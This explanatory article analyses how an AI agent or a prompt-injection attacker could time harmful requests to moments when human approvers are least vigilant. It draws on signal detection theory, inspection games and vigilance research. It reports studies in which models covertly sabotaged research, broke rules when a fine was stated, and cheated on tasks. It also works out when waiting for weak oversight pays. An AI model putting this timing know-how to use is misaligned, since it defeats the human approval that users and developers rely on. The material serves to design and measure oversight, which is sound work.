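# Adversarial timing against people who approve AI actions

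## Human approval of AI actions and how a checker's errors are measured

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files and calling on other services. Some of these actions can destroy data or expose secrets, so developers often build in an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person to allow or refuse a proposed action. This person, the approver, is often the user who set the task. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause for approval while the agent is running.

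An approval gate protects only as well as the approver checks, and people check less carefully at some times than at others. Adversarial timing means choosing when to make a request so that the approver is less likely to refuse it. Judging how much an agent could gain from this requires measuring the approver's errors. The share of harmful requests that the approver refuses is not an adequate measure on its own.

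### What the approver decides on

The most common way to approve AI actions is through a permission prompt for a single command. In Manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The user usually sees the raw command on one line and allows or refuses it. Wang and colleagues note that one request to reorganise a login module can set off dozens of such prompts. Many products also offer an "always allow" button, which turns a single decision into a standing permission. This matters for timing because one careless click also approves similar actions later, when the user might have checked them properly.

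Users approve plans earlier and less often than individual actions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and it normally edits nothing until the user approves. The user also chooses whether to approve each later edit or leave the edits to an automatic check. People find a plan easier to reason about than a command, but a plan only describes future actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that experienced developers take the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do.

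Code review happens after the agent has finished the work. The user or a colleague reads the changes, often as a "diff" that marks every added and deleted line, and accepts or rejects them. This leaves the agent's actions largely unchecked, because a command can wipe a database, or a file read can expose a password, without altering any of the code under review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

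Automatic checks now come before many of these human approvals. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start in a mode where a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the program goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Sending an action to a person instead of deciding it automatically is called escalation. Human approval has become rarer in Claude Code, but it is still used for escalated cases, for plans, and for users who prefer Manual mode.

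The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed this requirement until 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

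### Who could gain from a lapse

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists four reasons an agent may propose a dangerous action. Only some of them give anyone a motive to choose when the action is proposed. The agent may be overeager and exceed what the user authorised in order to finish the job. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. An attacker may have hijacked it through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a web page, file or tool output that the agent will read. Or the agent may be misaligned, pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend.

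The attacker behind a prompt injection clearly benefits when the approver is distracted, and a misaligned agent might too. An overeager or mistaken agent gains nothing from the distraction itself.

The evidence is clearer for prompt injection than for misalignment. Prompt injection works against current systems. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs in July 2026, planted instructions succeeded in 19% of attempts against a leading OpenAI model running with full access and no approval step. They succeeded in none of 720 attempts against Anthropic's own models behind the automatic check. Anthropic had an interest in that comparison with a competitor, but the 19% rate is enough to show that hijacking is a practical problem. On misalignment, Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not then see models pursuing goals of their own in practice, although a 2026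 post on its Alignment Science blog reported tests in which models covertly sabotaged research they objected to.

### Why attention rises and falls

Time on task is how long a person has been on watch without a break. Gawron (2019) recounts in *The Watching* that radar operators in the Second World War became less likely to detect a signal the longer they had been on watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

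The time of day and the date matter regardless of how many prompts an approver has already answered. An approver may be tired or hurried even at the first prompt of a session if it arrives at four in the morning or on the last afternoon before a holiday.

People also respond more weakly to a prompt they have seen many times, an effect called habituation. A busy agent can produce fifty prompts in half an hour, so this can happen even in the morning, when the approver is rested and has just started work.

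These causes need different fixes. A break ends a long watch but does little for someone an alert has just woken. A cap on the number of prompts slows habituation but doesn't help with a long, quiet watch. The causes also tend to rise together, which makes field data hard to interpret. In a test Anthropic ran, approvers refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts in a session grew, but sessions with more prompts have usually also lasted longer, so either habituation or tiredness could explain the result.

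### Coincidence, selection and deliberate choice

Suppose an approver works an eight-hour shift and refuses 84% of harmful requests during the first seven hours but 50% in the last. An overeager or mistaken agent may make a harmful request in that last hour because its task happened to reach a risky step then. If such requests are spread evenly over the shift, the approver refuses about 80% of them, only four percentage points below the rate for the first seven hours.

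Adversarial timing can also arise through selection, a less familiar route. Developers train models partly on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by what users accept. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a tired overseer may approve a plan that an alert one would not. If developers then count approvals as successes, training strengthens whatever behaviour preceded the tired approvals. The paper's examples concern the content of requests, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans, but the same reasoning applies to timing. If requests late in a session succeed more often, training can favour behaviour that happens to place them late. This could happen without the agent having any concept of tiredness or anyone intending it. However, approvals would have to feed back into training, the agent's behaviour would have to affect when its requests arrive, and the difference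 in approval rates would have to be large enough to influence training.

Deliberate choice requires more of the agent, which must have some estimate of when the approver is inattentive, be able to wait, and have a goal that waiting serves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent able to predict what an overseer will not inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing accordingly, but their position paper does not test this experimentally. In a prompt injection attack, the human attacker can do the planning instead of the agent.

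The difference affects which remedies work. Suppose better training for the approver raises their refusal rate for harmful requests from 84% to 95% in the seven good hours but leaves it at 50% in the last hour. Average detection rises to 89%, which helps if harmful requests arrive at weak moments only by coincidence, but an adversary who picks the last hour still faces a 50% chance of refusal. The relevant measure against that adversary is worst-moment detection, the chance that the approver refuses a harmful request at the time when that chance is lowest. When the timing results from selection during the AI's training, the remedy has to come earlier. Mitchell and colleagues would let developers use approvals as a training signal only where they audit those approvals against independent measures of oversight quality.

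It is hard to tell from a log of requests whether an agent is timing risky requests based on the approver's state. Deployment and clean-up often come at the end of a coding task, so risky requests may cluster at the end of the day even when the approver's state has no effect on their timing.

### Signal detection theory

Describing how much worse a checker has become requires terms for the four possible outcomes at an approval gate. The approver may refuse a harmful request (a hit), approve a harmful request (a miss), refuse a harmless request (a false alarm), or approve a harmless request. Textbooks call the last outcome a "correct rejection" because the observer rejects the idea that a signal, here a harmful request, is present. At a gate this outcome is an approval, so "correct approval" is less confusing.

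Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on how people perceive faint signals, explains these outcomes with two quantities. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to the monitoring of AI systems, where overseers look for cues of risk and may lack the attention, motivation or training to notice them.

The theory supposes that each request raises some amount of suspicion in the approver. Harmful requests usually raise more than harmless ones, but some harmless commands look alarming and some harmful ones look routine. The levels of suspicion for the two kinds of request therefore form overlapping bell curves. The approver sets a threshold and refuses every request whose suspicion level is above it.

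Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their standard deviation, which is the same for both in the basic theory. At d′ = 0, the approver cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centres. When c is positive, a request must look more suspicious than the midpoint before the approver refuses it, and when c is negative, less suspicion is enough.

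Both quantities follow from two rates that an observer can count. Let H be the hit rate, the share of harmful requests refused, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests refused. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.023) is about −2. With the midpoint as zero, the harmful curve has its centre at d′/2 and the harmless curve at −d′/2, so that

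z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the lower line from the upper gives the sensitivity, and adding them gives the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Separating d′ from c is useful because two different explanations can fit the same bad decisions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that accept or reject other systems' work, considers what happens when that work comes with a long record of how it was done. A convincing record might make flawed work look sound, which would lower d′. Or the record might contain more claims than the overseer can confirm and push it towards rejection, which would move c and produce false alarms on sound work.

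### Where the threshold should lie

There is a best place for the threshold, and it depends on how common harmful requests are and on what each outcome is worth. The share of requests that are harmful is their prevalence. An approver who wants the best overall result should refuse when the expected gain from refusing exceeds the expected gain from approving. That rule sets a cut-off, β, for the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a given level of suspicion is under a harmful request than under a harmless one. Gawron gives the best value, which in the terms of an approval gate reads

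β = [P(harmless) ÷ P(harmful)] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The best criterion with equal bell curves is then c = ln(β) ÷ d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the stakes on a harmful request are 100 times those on a harmless one, so the last bracket equals 1/100. The formula gives these results.

| Harmful requests | Sensitivity | Best c | Hits | False alarms |
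|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | d′ = 2 | 0.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | d′ = 2 | 1.2 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | d′ = 2 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | d′ = 1 | 0.0 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | d′ = 1 | 2.3 | 4% | 0.3% |

When harm is rare, an approver who correctly weighs missed harms against needless refusals will still let most of the harm through. Lower sensitivity makes this much worse, because weak evidence cannot overcome a strong expectation that the request is harmless. A very high approval rate therefore does not prove that the approver is lazy. Higher stakes lower the threshold for refusing. If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, d′ = 2, and a miss matters 10,000 times as much as refusing a harmless request, the best policy catches 98% of harmful requests. It also refuses 56% of harmless ones, which few people would tolerate across dozens of prompts a day.

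The approver may also face different consequences from everyone else. A false alarm delays the approver's work at once, while the harm from a miss may come later and fall on others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, says that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and not necessarily growing trust. If 1 in 100 actions is bad and the approver feels only a tenth of the true harm from a miss, the best criterion for that person rises from 0 to 1.2, and the hit rate drops from 84% to 44% even though the approver is just as attentive.

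Experience can reinforce the shift. Gawron describes a "vicious circle" hypothesis, in which observers judge how common signals are by how often they themselves report one. When they miss some, signals seem rarer, so they raise their threshold for reporting and miss more. Permission prompts seem prone to this, since a harmful action that goes unnoticed after approval looks just like a harmless one.

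Adversarial timing also upsets the calculation, because the formula assumes that the approver knows the prevalence when deciding. If the average prevalence is 1 in 1,000 and an adversary places every harmful request in one tenth of the traffic, the prevalence in that tenth is 1 in 100. An approver using a criterion of 1.2, which is correct for the average, would catch 44% of the harmful requests, but could catch 84% at the same sensitivity by using the correct criterion for that tenth.

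### Two ways to fall from 84% to 50%

An approver with d′ = 2 and c = 0 has a threshold one standard deviation below the centre of the harmful curve and one above the centre of the harmless curve, and so refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. If the hit rate falls to 50% some hours later, at least two changes could explain it. The right-hand columns below show what each would mean for 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful.

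| State of the approver | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | about 2 | 157 |
| Criterion has risen | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 5 | 23 |
| Sensitivity has fallen | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 5 | 157 |

If the criterion has risen to 1, the approver can still tell the two kinds of request apart as well as before but needs to be more suspicious before refusing, so both hits and false alarms fall. If sensitivity has fallen to 1, harmful requests have come to look more like harmless ones, and false alarms stay where they were. Here c rises to 0.5 even though the approver is no less ready to refuse a harmless request, because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which moved when the harmful curve shifted towards the other. If the approver had moved the threshold to the new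 midpoint (c = 0), hits would have fallen to 69% and false alarms would have risen to 31%. *Beyond detection rate* (2025), a methodological article on vigilance research, describes this pattern of fewer hits and more false alarms as a loss of sensitivity.

The remedies therefore differ. A raised criterion comes down when refusal has fewer downsides or harm is more salient, for example when approvers have a more accurate idea of how often harmful requests occur or are assured that nobody will blame them for delay. Returning c to 0 brings the hit rate back to 84% and the false-alarm rate back to 16%.

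Urging the approver with reduced sensitivity to be stricter has a far worse result. At d′ = 1, a hit rate of 84% requires c = −0.5, which raises the false alarm rate to 50%. The approver would then refuse half of all harmless requests, giving the user good reason to switch the prompts off. That approver needs clearer evidence or rest. Even a fully alert person sometimes lacks the evidence to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of the 290 reports it analysed to uninformative approval prompts, which show a command without its effect on the user's files. A short instruction to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and changing the approver's criterion does not reveal that code.

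The hit rate is 50% in both cases, so an organisation cannot use it to choose a remedy. Overall accuracy has the same weakness. With d′ = 2 and equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, an approver at c = 1 approves half the harmful requests and one at c = −1 refuses half the harmless ones, yet both are right 74% of the time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a real case in which two designs of AI decision aid led to similar performance but shifted people's evidence thresholds differently.

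Approval fatigue may also lead an approver to judge some requests as well as ever and approve the rest unread. If an approver who started at d′ = 2 and c = 0 approves 41% of prompts unread, hits fall to 50% and false alarms to 9%. The formulas then give d′ = 1.3 and c = 0.7, which would wrongly imply that the approver has become more lenient and worse at telling good requests from bad. The approver's judgement is unchanged on the prompts they read, which suggests sending fewer prompts or adding a gate that makes the approver look at each one.

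### Measuring errors at a working gate

The false-alarm rate is the easier error rate to estimate because, when nearly all requests are harmless, it is close to the overall refusal rate. But people also refuse requests for reasons other than suspicion. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans, and a user may well reject a plan because it is clumsy. Counting every rejected plan as a false alarm would make approvers look far more suspicious than they are.

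Hits are much harder to measure, because real harmful requests are rare and a miss may never be discovered. An organisation can look for misses with random audits, which are later, closer checks of randomly chosen actions. It can also add inserted test cases to the queue. These are harmless imitations of harmful requests, and the organisation knows the correct answer to each in advance.

Very low false-alarm rates also make it hard to tell a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion. *Beyond detection rate* identifies this problem in the standard laboratory tasks, where observers raise so few false alarms at the start that the rate has no room to fall, so a later drop in hits could reflect either change. Permission prompts have the same problem. If an approver's false-alarm rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, the criterion has changed substantially, but the expected number of refusals over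 200 harmless prompts falls only from 1 to 0.2. If the approver refuses no harmless requests, z(F) has no finite value and neither formula works without a statistical correction.

The theory's assumptions may also fail. Gawron reports four objections by the psychologist Donald Broadbent: the two curves may not be normal with equal spread, evidence may not fit on a single scale, observers may not know how probable each experience is under either condition, and they may not be rational. Unequal spread seems likely at an approval gate, where some harmful requests are blatant and others are nearly invisible. If the spread is unequal, d′ calculated in the usual way changes even when only the criterion has moved. Measuring the same approver at several criteria, for example by varying the stated penalty for an error, shows whether the assumption of normal curves with equal spread holds.

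For adversarial timing, the estimates must also be specific to a time in the shift, which takes a lot of data. With 20 test cases in one hour, a measured hit rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of about 28% to 72%. Covering eight separate hours at that precision takes 160 test cases. Pooling them gives a much more precise estimate, but only of the average hit rate across those hours.

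## Models of an adversary that chooses when to ask

Predicting how an adversary will use a weak hour requires game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The closest model is the inspection game, in which an inspector with limited time or staff monitors an inspectee who may gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to arms-control studies of the 1960s, and later work covers tax audits, fare dodging and pollution. At an approval gate, the approver is the inspector, and the inspectee is a misaligned agent or an attacker who has hijacked an agent.

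### When a violation pays

Suppose that an unnoticed violation gains the inspectee g, a detected one costs L, and obeying the rule brings nothing either way. If the inspector detects a violation with probability p, the expected payoff from violating is

(1 − p) × g − p × L = g − p × (g + L)

This is positive only when p is below g/(g + L). Above that threshold, an inspectee who cares only about the payoff will obey. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state that has signed an arms treaty. The threshold depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

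Avenhaus also applies the reasoning to ticket checks in Munich. A passenger who skips the fare saves it if no inspector comes and otherwise pays the fine, so the threshold inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine. If the fine is twenty times the fare, checking one passenger in twenty removes the gain. Munich's figures roughly matched the formula, yet the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time, and that the checks took too little account of when different passengers travel. The detection rate in the formula must be the one the violator faces, which may be far from the average.

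### One average, two kinds of hour

Suppose an approval gate detects 60% of harmful requests during 20 hours of the day and 10% during the other 4. Its average detection rate is (20 × 60% + 4 × 10%) ÷ 24, or 51.7%. If an adversary gains g = 1 from an undetected request and loses L = 4 from a detected one, attempts are worthwhile only when the detection rate is below 20%. At the average rate, a harmful request has an expected payoff of −1.58. But an adversary who knows the schedule can ask during the weak hours, when the expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5.

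Moving effort from strong hours to weak ones changes this without extra staff. Total detection is the same in the first three rows below.

| Schedule | 20 strong hours | 4 weak hours | Average | Payoff at the adversary's best hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 10% | 51.7% | +0.50 |
| Small shift | 57% | 25% | 51.7% | −0.25 |
| Even | 51.7% | 51.7% | 51.7% | −1.58 |
| Even, but effort in weak hours is half as productive | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.7% | −1.29 |

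Taking three percentage points from the strong hours is enough to deter this adversary, but making all hours equally strong deters a much wider range of adversaries. Under the original schedule, the weak hours deter only adversaries who would lose at least nine times what they could gain, while under the even schedule a loss slightly smaller than the gain is enough.

The last row allows for the likelihood that an hour of checking detects less once it is moved to the weak hours, as it will if those hours are weak because people are tired. Average detection falls by six points, which an organisation that tracked only the average would record as a decline, but worst-moment detection rises from 10% to 45.7%.

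An adversary who knows nothing about the schedule and picks an hour at random faces a 51.7% chance of detection, so the original schedule does deter them. If the adversary has partial knowledge and picks a weak hour with probability w, the chance of detection is 60% − 50% × w, which falls below the 20% threshold only when w exceeds 80%. Picking at random gives a w of 17%, so the adversary needs good information. This protection depends heavily on the loss L. If L is 1 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 50% and w only has to exceed 20%, slightly more than random picking gives.

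Secretly moving the weak hours to random times each day would also limit an adversary to 51.7%. This works for gaps in staffing, which can be rescheduled, but not for sleepiness at four in the morning.

### Inspections that the adversary can see or count

Inspection theorists have calculated how much a violator gains from watching the inspector. In one of Avenhaus's models, a thorough check at the end of a period always finds a violation, one earlier check may find it sooner, and the violator gains more the longer it goes undiscovered. If neither check ever errs, a violator who can see whether the earlier check has happened can expect to go undiscovered for half the period, compared with about 37% of it for one who cannot. Watching does not always help, however. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) examines two error-free checks spread over three possible dates and finds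 that a violator who plans step by step does no better than one who fixes a plan at the start.

An adversary's ability to count inspections can also matter. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspector has fewer inspections than periods, and the inspectee can count them as they happen. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period, and catching one ends the game. Suppose a day has six four-hour blocks and one inspection, and L is still four times g. The inspector's best policy is to inspect the first block with probability 1/10. As long as the inspection remains unused, the probability rises to 1/9 for the second block, then 1/8, 1/7 and 1/6, and finally 1 for the last block.

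If the inspector commits to these odds in advance, the inspectee's best reply is to obey until the inspection is over and then violate. The inspection happens before the last block half the time, so this strategy gives the inspectee an expected payoff of 0.5. A second inspection cuts this to 0.18. Inspecting each block independently, with a probability just above 20%, would deter violations throughout the day, because an inspection at noon would not change the chance of another in the afternoon. This would require about 1.2 inspections a day on average, but the workload would be uneven, with no inspections on about a quarter of days.

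Avenhaus and colleagues use the term "inspector leadership" for committing to odds in advance. The inspector publishes the probability of a check but keeps the result of each random draw secret. In von Stengel's game, an inspector who can commit does better than one who cannot, because the inspectee no longer risks a violation while the inspector has inspections left.

### Limited analysts and security alerts

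Security teams have a similar problem because intrusion-detection software raises far more alerts than analysts can investigate, and most are false. Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, model a defender who sets odds for assigning alerts to analysts and an attacker who knows those odds and chooses which system to attack and how. In their generated test cases, which had 20 systems and ten analysts, the defender lost between 1 and 10 from an undetected attack, depending on the target. With four types of alert, the defender's expected loss was 7.52 under odds calculated for this attacker, 9.09 under the common practice of taking the highest-priority alerts first, and 9.65 when alerts were assigned at random.

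So unpredictability alone is not enough. Both simpler policies overprotected some systems and left others exposed, and the attacker targeted the exposed ones. The same can happen with hours. Suppose a harmful request in the four weak hours gains the attacker 6, perhaps because nobody is awake to undo the damage, while L stays at 4. That raises the threshold for those hours to 60%, so the even schedule, at 51.7%, no longer deters attacks in them. The same total effort could supply 60% in those four hours and 50% in the other twenty, which would remove the attacker's gain at every hour.

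*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to modelling timing, because its attacker sees the backlog of alerts and chooses again in every period. The attacker also knows the defender's policy and past investigations, but not which alerts the defender is about to pick. A fixed order of priority fails because the attacker can choose attacks that rarely reach the top of the list. The researchers therefore trained a defending program and an attacking program against each other to produce a policy that chooses alerts to investigate at random, with odds that depend on the backlog. On intrusion and fraud data, this policy beat the alternatives in nearly all cases, even when the real attacker differed from the assumed one.

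Both models give the attacker this much knowledge because, when one side's gain is the other's loss, a less informed attacker can only make the defender better off. The result against a fully informed attacker is therefore a lower bound on how well the defender does. Neither model accounts for analysts' investigations getting worse during a shift.

### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. A program called a guard gives each action proposed by a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability depends on ℓ, the number of escalations so far:

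r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here C is the reviewer's capacity, s is the loss of reliability with each review beyond C, set at 0.02, and r_min is the minimum reliability, set at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards. Since r is a hit rate, the model does not distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a raised criterion.

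Turan applied this to 125 actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases such as disguised commands and harmless ones that look alarming. Of these, 42 were labelled safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones the guard should block. The last two groups, 83 actions in total, counted as dangerous. When the guard escalates a larger share of actions to the reviewer, it allows fewer dangerous ones itself, but the reviewer tires and approves more of them.

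| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore rises with the share escalated up to a point, then falls. At a capacity of 25, escalating everything leaves about the last 60 reviews at the 20% floor, while escalating 64% leaves only about 15 there. By contrast, when Turan treated the reviewer as perfect and weighted a missed blocked action 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest total penalty under the guard's scores was to escalate almost everything.

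In this model, the order of the actions matters as well as their number. Under the formula, with a capacity of 25 and every action escalated, the same reviewer lets through 37% of the danger if the 83 dangerous actions come first and 74% if the same actions come last. Turan also simulated a reviewer overloaded with routine requests, who stayed reliable for longer when the guard escalated fewer of them.

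These figures cannot be used to set a limit for a real team. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, and says that the inverted U follows from that assumption. If a reviewer could handle all 125 requests without tiring, full escalation would be the safest policy. The curve also leaves out recovery, so breaks have no effect. Turan builds on an earlier model in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which also ties human accuracy to the number of cases handled. But that model has separate settings for starting, peak and base performance, so it can represent a reviewer who warms up before tiring.

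The reference labels, set by one author, Turan, are also uncertain. To see how far reviewers might disagree, Turan had an AI model label the actions as three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45, which means that much of the "danger" in the table depends on who is judging. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the personas did. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, whereas nearly all actions at a working gate are harmless. The model is good evidence that escalating more can backfire if reviewers tire quickly enough, but it doesn't show how quickly they tire.

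### What an agent loses when the approver refuses

The deterrence condition requires that the adversary suffer a loss, L, when caught, and an AI agent may not. A smuggler or an embezzler risks prison, but when a user refuses an agent's command, the agent usually just carries on with the task. If L is zero, the threshold is 100%, so only certain detection would deter the agent.

A refusal still blocks the action, so an approval gate is more useful than an inspection after the damage. But if refusals have no further consequences, the agent can keep asking. If the approver judged each attempt independently, with a 60% chance of detecting it, at least one of five attempts would succeed 92% of the time. The agent would have little reason to time its requests, because it could ask now and try again later, when the approver is less vigilant. Timing is worthwhile when a refusal has serious consequences,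 such as the user ending the session or the developer investigating and retraining the model. A misaligned agent with long-term aims could lose a great deal that way, while an attacker who plants the same instructions in front of thousands of agents loses little from any one failure.

Experiments with current models suggest that stating a penalty can reduce compliance. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models on choosing a supplier under a rule requiring environmental certification. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models, including a drop from 100% to 34% in Google's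 Gemini 3 Flash.

The fine only equalled the saving, so a pure cost-cutter would break the rule. But the deterrence condition doesn't explain why the same models obeyed when there was no fine. The researchers compare this to a study of daycare centres, where a fine for late pickup led more parents to come late, apparently because they took it as a price. Publishing the odds of an audit, as recommended under inspector leadership, could therefore increase violations by some models. The models were weighing costs for an employer and not pursuing hidden aims, and their stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of violations.

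In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), announcing surveillance made AI agents cheat less on their tasks, as expected, though the size of the effect depended on the model. The largest drop was in the Chinese model Kimi K3, from 95% to 43%. That is still a lot of cheating, and the paper concludes that safeguards may have to restrict what agents can do instead of warning them. Nobody can yet assign a reliable g or L to an AI agent. Avenhaus and Krieger write that even for human violators, one can often estimate these values only very roughly.

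### Whether it can wait, and what it knows

Inspection games usually let the inspectee wait without penalty, but a coding agent's session may end before the approver's vigilance drops. If a session of h hours starts at a random time of day, it overlaps a single four-hour block of weak vigilance with probability (4 + h)/24. That is 25% for a two-hour session and 67% for a twelve-hour one, so long-running agents are much more likely to get an opportunity.

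The adversary's willingness to wait also depends on the loss L. With L = 4, a harmful request in a strong hour loses on average, so the adversary loses nothing by waiting. If L is zero but the adversary gets only one attempt, asking at once succeeds 40% of the time and waiting for a weak hour succeeds 90% of the time. Waiting is then better only if the adversary has more than a 44% chance of still being at work when the weak hour comes.

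The models of security alerts assume that the attacker knows the whole policy, which is more than most agents could learn about an approver's day. Tests of AI systems are needed to establish how much they can infer. In the worked example, when effort in weak hours is half as productive, levelling the schedule to guard against an informed adversary lowers detection of harmful requests that arrive at random from 51.7% to 45.7%. Against an adversary who knows the schedule, it raises detection from 10% to 45.7%. Levelling detects more overall if the chance that a harmful request comes from such an adversary exceeds one in seven.

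## Laboratory experiments on attention over time and on rare targets

The worked examples of weak hours assumed a figure for how much an approver's detection declines. Psychologists have measured such declines since the 1940s, mostly by having volunteers watch a display for rare signals. Watching a display differs from answering approval requests, so the size of the decline in the laboratory does not transfer directly to approvers. The experiments are more useful for showing when detection declines and which kind of error becomes more common.

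### The clock test

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why trained radar observers missed more submarines as a flight went on. Mackworth built a laboratory imitation of the job, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved round a blank white face, one step a second, and skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 steps. Volunteers had to report each skip.

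On a two-hour watch, volunteers reported about 84% of the skips in the first half-hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth. Later experiments found a similar pattern of decline. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes.

For adversarial timing, this early levelling-off matters more than the fall. Average detection over Mackworth's watch was about 76%, only four percentage points above the worst half-hour. An adversary who waited from the second half-hour to the fourth would face a detection rate only two points lower. By contrast, in Turan's model of a tiring reviewer, reliability falls from 100% to 20% over 40 reviews. If approvers resemble Mackworth's volunteers, time on watch gives an adversary little reason to wait beyond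 the first half-hour. However, group averages can hide individuals who get much worse, and they don't show brief lapses.

Mackworth also told some volunteers that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should expect more signals then. The warning had no effect, but a telephone call after an hour urging volunteers to try harder raised detection sharply. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, attributes this to the interruption rather than the urging, because a half-hour break from the task also improved detection. Telling approvers which hours are dangerous may therefore achieve little on its own.

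Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that detection of stationary signals declined only slightly, with essentially all of the decline in about the first 35 minutes. Detection of moving signals declined more, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. A command on a screen stays still, so the smaller decline is the better guide for approvers. Teichner also criticized the evidence because most volunteers had hardly practised and few researchers had established how visible the signal was to begin with. Many approvers have more practice than those volunteers because they answer prompts every day.

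### When sensitivity falls

Psychologists began applying signal detection theory to these experiments in 1963 and immediately got conflicting results. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion rose during a watch while sensitivity held steady, but Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell.

Raja Parasuraman and D. R. Davies proposed in 1977 that each result was right for a different kind of task. They separated tasks by event rate, the number of items of any kind that appear per minute, and by whether the observer must compare each item with memory. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgement is on display, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In a successive task, the two lights dim together, and the observer has to remember how bright they usually are. Parasuraman and Davies argued that sensitivity falls only in successive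 tasks with a high event rate.

Parasuraman tested this in 1979 with sounds. Volunteers in the simultaneous task listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, and those in the successive task listened for a tone slightly louder than usual. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and rate, which suggests that the criterion rose in each. Sensitivity fell only in the successive task at 30 sounds a minute.

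Judi See and colleagues (1995) then pooled 42 studies, with 138 experimental conditions, in *Meta-analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance*. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, including many outside the fast successive group. The mean effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55. See and colleagues calculated each effect by dividing the fall in sensitivity by a measure of the unexplained variation in that study, so these figures are not falls in d′ itself, and a small but very consistent loss could produce a large effect.

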